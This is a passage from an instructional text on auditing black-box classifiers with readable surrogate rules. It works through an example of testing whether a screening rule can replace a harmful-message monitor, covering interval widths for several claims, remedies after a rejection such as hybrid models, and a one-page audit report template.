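The same confidence interval can test both the original claim and a narrower one that only relaxes the margin, say from 5 points to 10. If the narrower claim concerns a different measure or group of cases, the intervals need to be wider, because each extra claim is another chance to pass by luck. With three claims, 98.3% intervals keep the overall risk at about that of a single 95% interval.

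Suppose that she wrote down three claims for the screening rule:

- it can replace the monitor for all messages;
- it can replace the monitor for phishing messages;
- it reproduces more than half of the monitor's alarms.

With the wider interval, the loss over all messages is between 9 and 31 points, so the first claim fails. Suppose that 40 of the 100 harmful messages were phishing and that the rule caught every phishing message that the monitor caught. With only 40 cases, the loss on phishing could still be as large as 11 points, so the second claim fails too. The third claim passes because the rule repeated 65% of the monitor's alarms, with an interval of 59% to 72%.

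She therefore accepts the rule for the narrower claim. The company may use it to explain many of the alarms to staff, as long as it also tells them that about a third have some other explanation. She does not allow the company to switch off the monitor.

The phishing result is promising enough to justify another test. She should set the sample size beforehand and use only new cases. If she instead added messages a few at a time and stopped as soon as the rule passed, a bad rule would have many chances to pass by luck.

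The black box may still be usable after its surrogate is rejected. The monitor caught 90% of the harmful messages, whether or not a short rule can describe it. But the company can't use the failed surrogate as evidence that the monitor is safe, so it has to support that claim another way.

### What to do after a rejection

The right remedy depends on why the surrogate failed. Fitting a rule of the same form directly to the true labels, as in the earlier comparison of three models, helps show whether the form is too weak or the surrogate imitates the classifier badly.

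| Remedy | When it makes sense | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Add terms | Fidelity is still rising with the length of the card | The card becomes harder to read |
| Fit separate rules | Most disagreements come from one kind of case | Each rule needs its own test cases |
| Build a hybrid | A short rule can settle the easy cases | The hard cases remain opaque |
| Query the black box | The auditor has a few specific questions | She learns little about anything she doesn't test |
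| Ask for deeper access | Secrecy is the main obstacle | The model may still be too complex to follow |
| Replace the black box | A readable model meets the margin on the true labels | It can't explain the old model's past decisions |

Adding terms is the easiest remedy to try. The builder can reuse the fitting cases but needs new ones for the final test. Separate rules need more data. If the company wants to make separate 5-point claims for maintenance work and for everything else, it may need 869 harmful cases of each kind.

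A hybrid uses a readable model for some cases and the black box for the rest. In Rafique and colleagues' design, each possible answer has its own linear model, which adds up weighted inputs to give a score. The linear models decide a case only if one answer's score exceeds every other by a required margin. Otherwise, the black box decides. The method chooses the weights and margins together. It penalises large margins, and the builder can increase that penalty so that the readable models decide more cases. From the black box, the method needs only predictions on the training cases, so the owner can keep the model secret.

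One test used survey data about young children in India to classify each child as having one of four kinds of illness or none. A random forest was right 66.0% of the time, and the hybrid was right 66.4% of the time, with its linear models deciding 77.7% of the cases. This was the most favourable result. On two other data sets, about coupons and forest types, accuracy fell steadily as the linear models took more cases. Fully interpretable models lost about 10 percentage points of accuracy on three of the four data sets.

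Rafique and colleagues emphasise that a hybrid is a new classifier, not a description of the old one. The company therefore has to test its predictions against the true labels, as it would for any other replacement.

For a monitor, a simpler hybrid may be enough. Suppose the card clears the 8,000 messages with the lowest totals and sends the other 2,000 to the monitor. This adds no alarms beyond those the monitor would have raised alone, and anyone can see why the card cleared 80% of the messages. If 2 of the 100 harmful messages are among those 8,000, the hybrid loses at most 2 points of detection. But 2 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 7%, so the company would need more harmful cases to show that the loss is within a 5-point margin. The reviewer would also still have to audit the monitor on the remaining 2,000 messages, which contain nearly all of the harmful ones.

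Querying the monitor directly is often the best remedy when the reviewer has a specific worry, such as whether a forged approval can cancel an alarm. The earlier test with added approvals can show this even if no surrogate matches the monitor well. The result supports claims only about forged approvals on the kind of action tested.

Deeper access helps most when the owner's secrecy is the main problem. If the file for a credit score lacks half of the score's inputs, getting them will probably help more than any change to the surrogate. Access to a neural network's weights may help less than it seems, since Liu and Yang's auditor did as well with queries alone in their simulated experiment. A company that buys its monitor from a vendor may be unable to get the missing inputs or the weights. The Federal Reserve acknowledges that vendors may withhold code, data and methods, but it still expects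 banks to understand a vendor's model and check its performance. A company could ask for audit access when it negotiates the contract, while it can still choose another vendor.

A company that replaces the black box with a readable model should keep a working copy of the old model, because people may challenge the old model's decisions long after it is retired.

### A one-page report

Before the test, the reviewer fills in and dates the claim, the harm and the margins. The example column uses the screening rule. If a row has no result, she writes "not tested" instead of deleting it.

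| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Main claim | The rule can replace the monitor for screening messages |
| Fallback claims | It can replace the monitor for phishing; it reproduces more than half of the monitor's alarms |
| Harm if the main claim is wrong | Each point of lost detection lets through one more harmful message a week |
| Margins and date set | 5 points of detection; 100 extra false alarms per 10,000 messages; group gaps within 3 points; set before the test |
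| Black box | Name, version, threshold, dates of access, and whether it returned scores or only labels |
| Surrogate | Every item with its definition and points, the threshold, and the version and instructions of any language model that reads the items |
| How the builder chose it | Number of candidate rules tried, and any other rules that fitted equally well |
| Test cases | 10,000 new messages, 100 of them harmful; source, dates and who labelled them |
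| Fidelity | Repeats 65% of the monitor's flags (95% interval 60% to 71%); agrees on 99% of unflagged messages |
| Detection | Monitor 90%, rule 70%; loss of 20 points (95% interval 11 to 29) |
| False alarms | 198 each, 120 of them shared; difference of 0 (95% interval −24 to 24) |
| Group gaps | Not tested |
| Faults tested on the black box | Each suspicion, the test and its result; the smallest planted fault that the auditor found |
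| Verdict | Rejected as a replacement, including for phishing; accepted as a partial description of the alarms |
| When to test again | After any update to the monitor or the reader, or if monthly agreement falls below a stated level |
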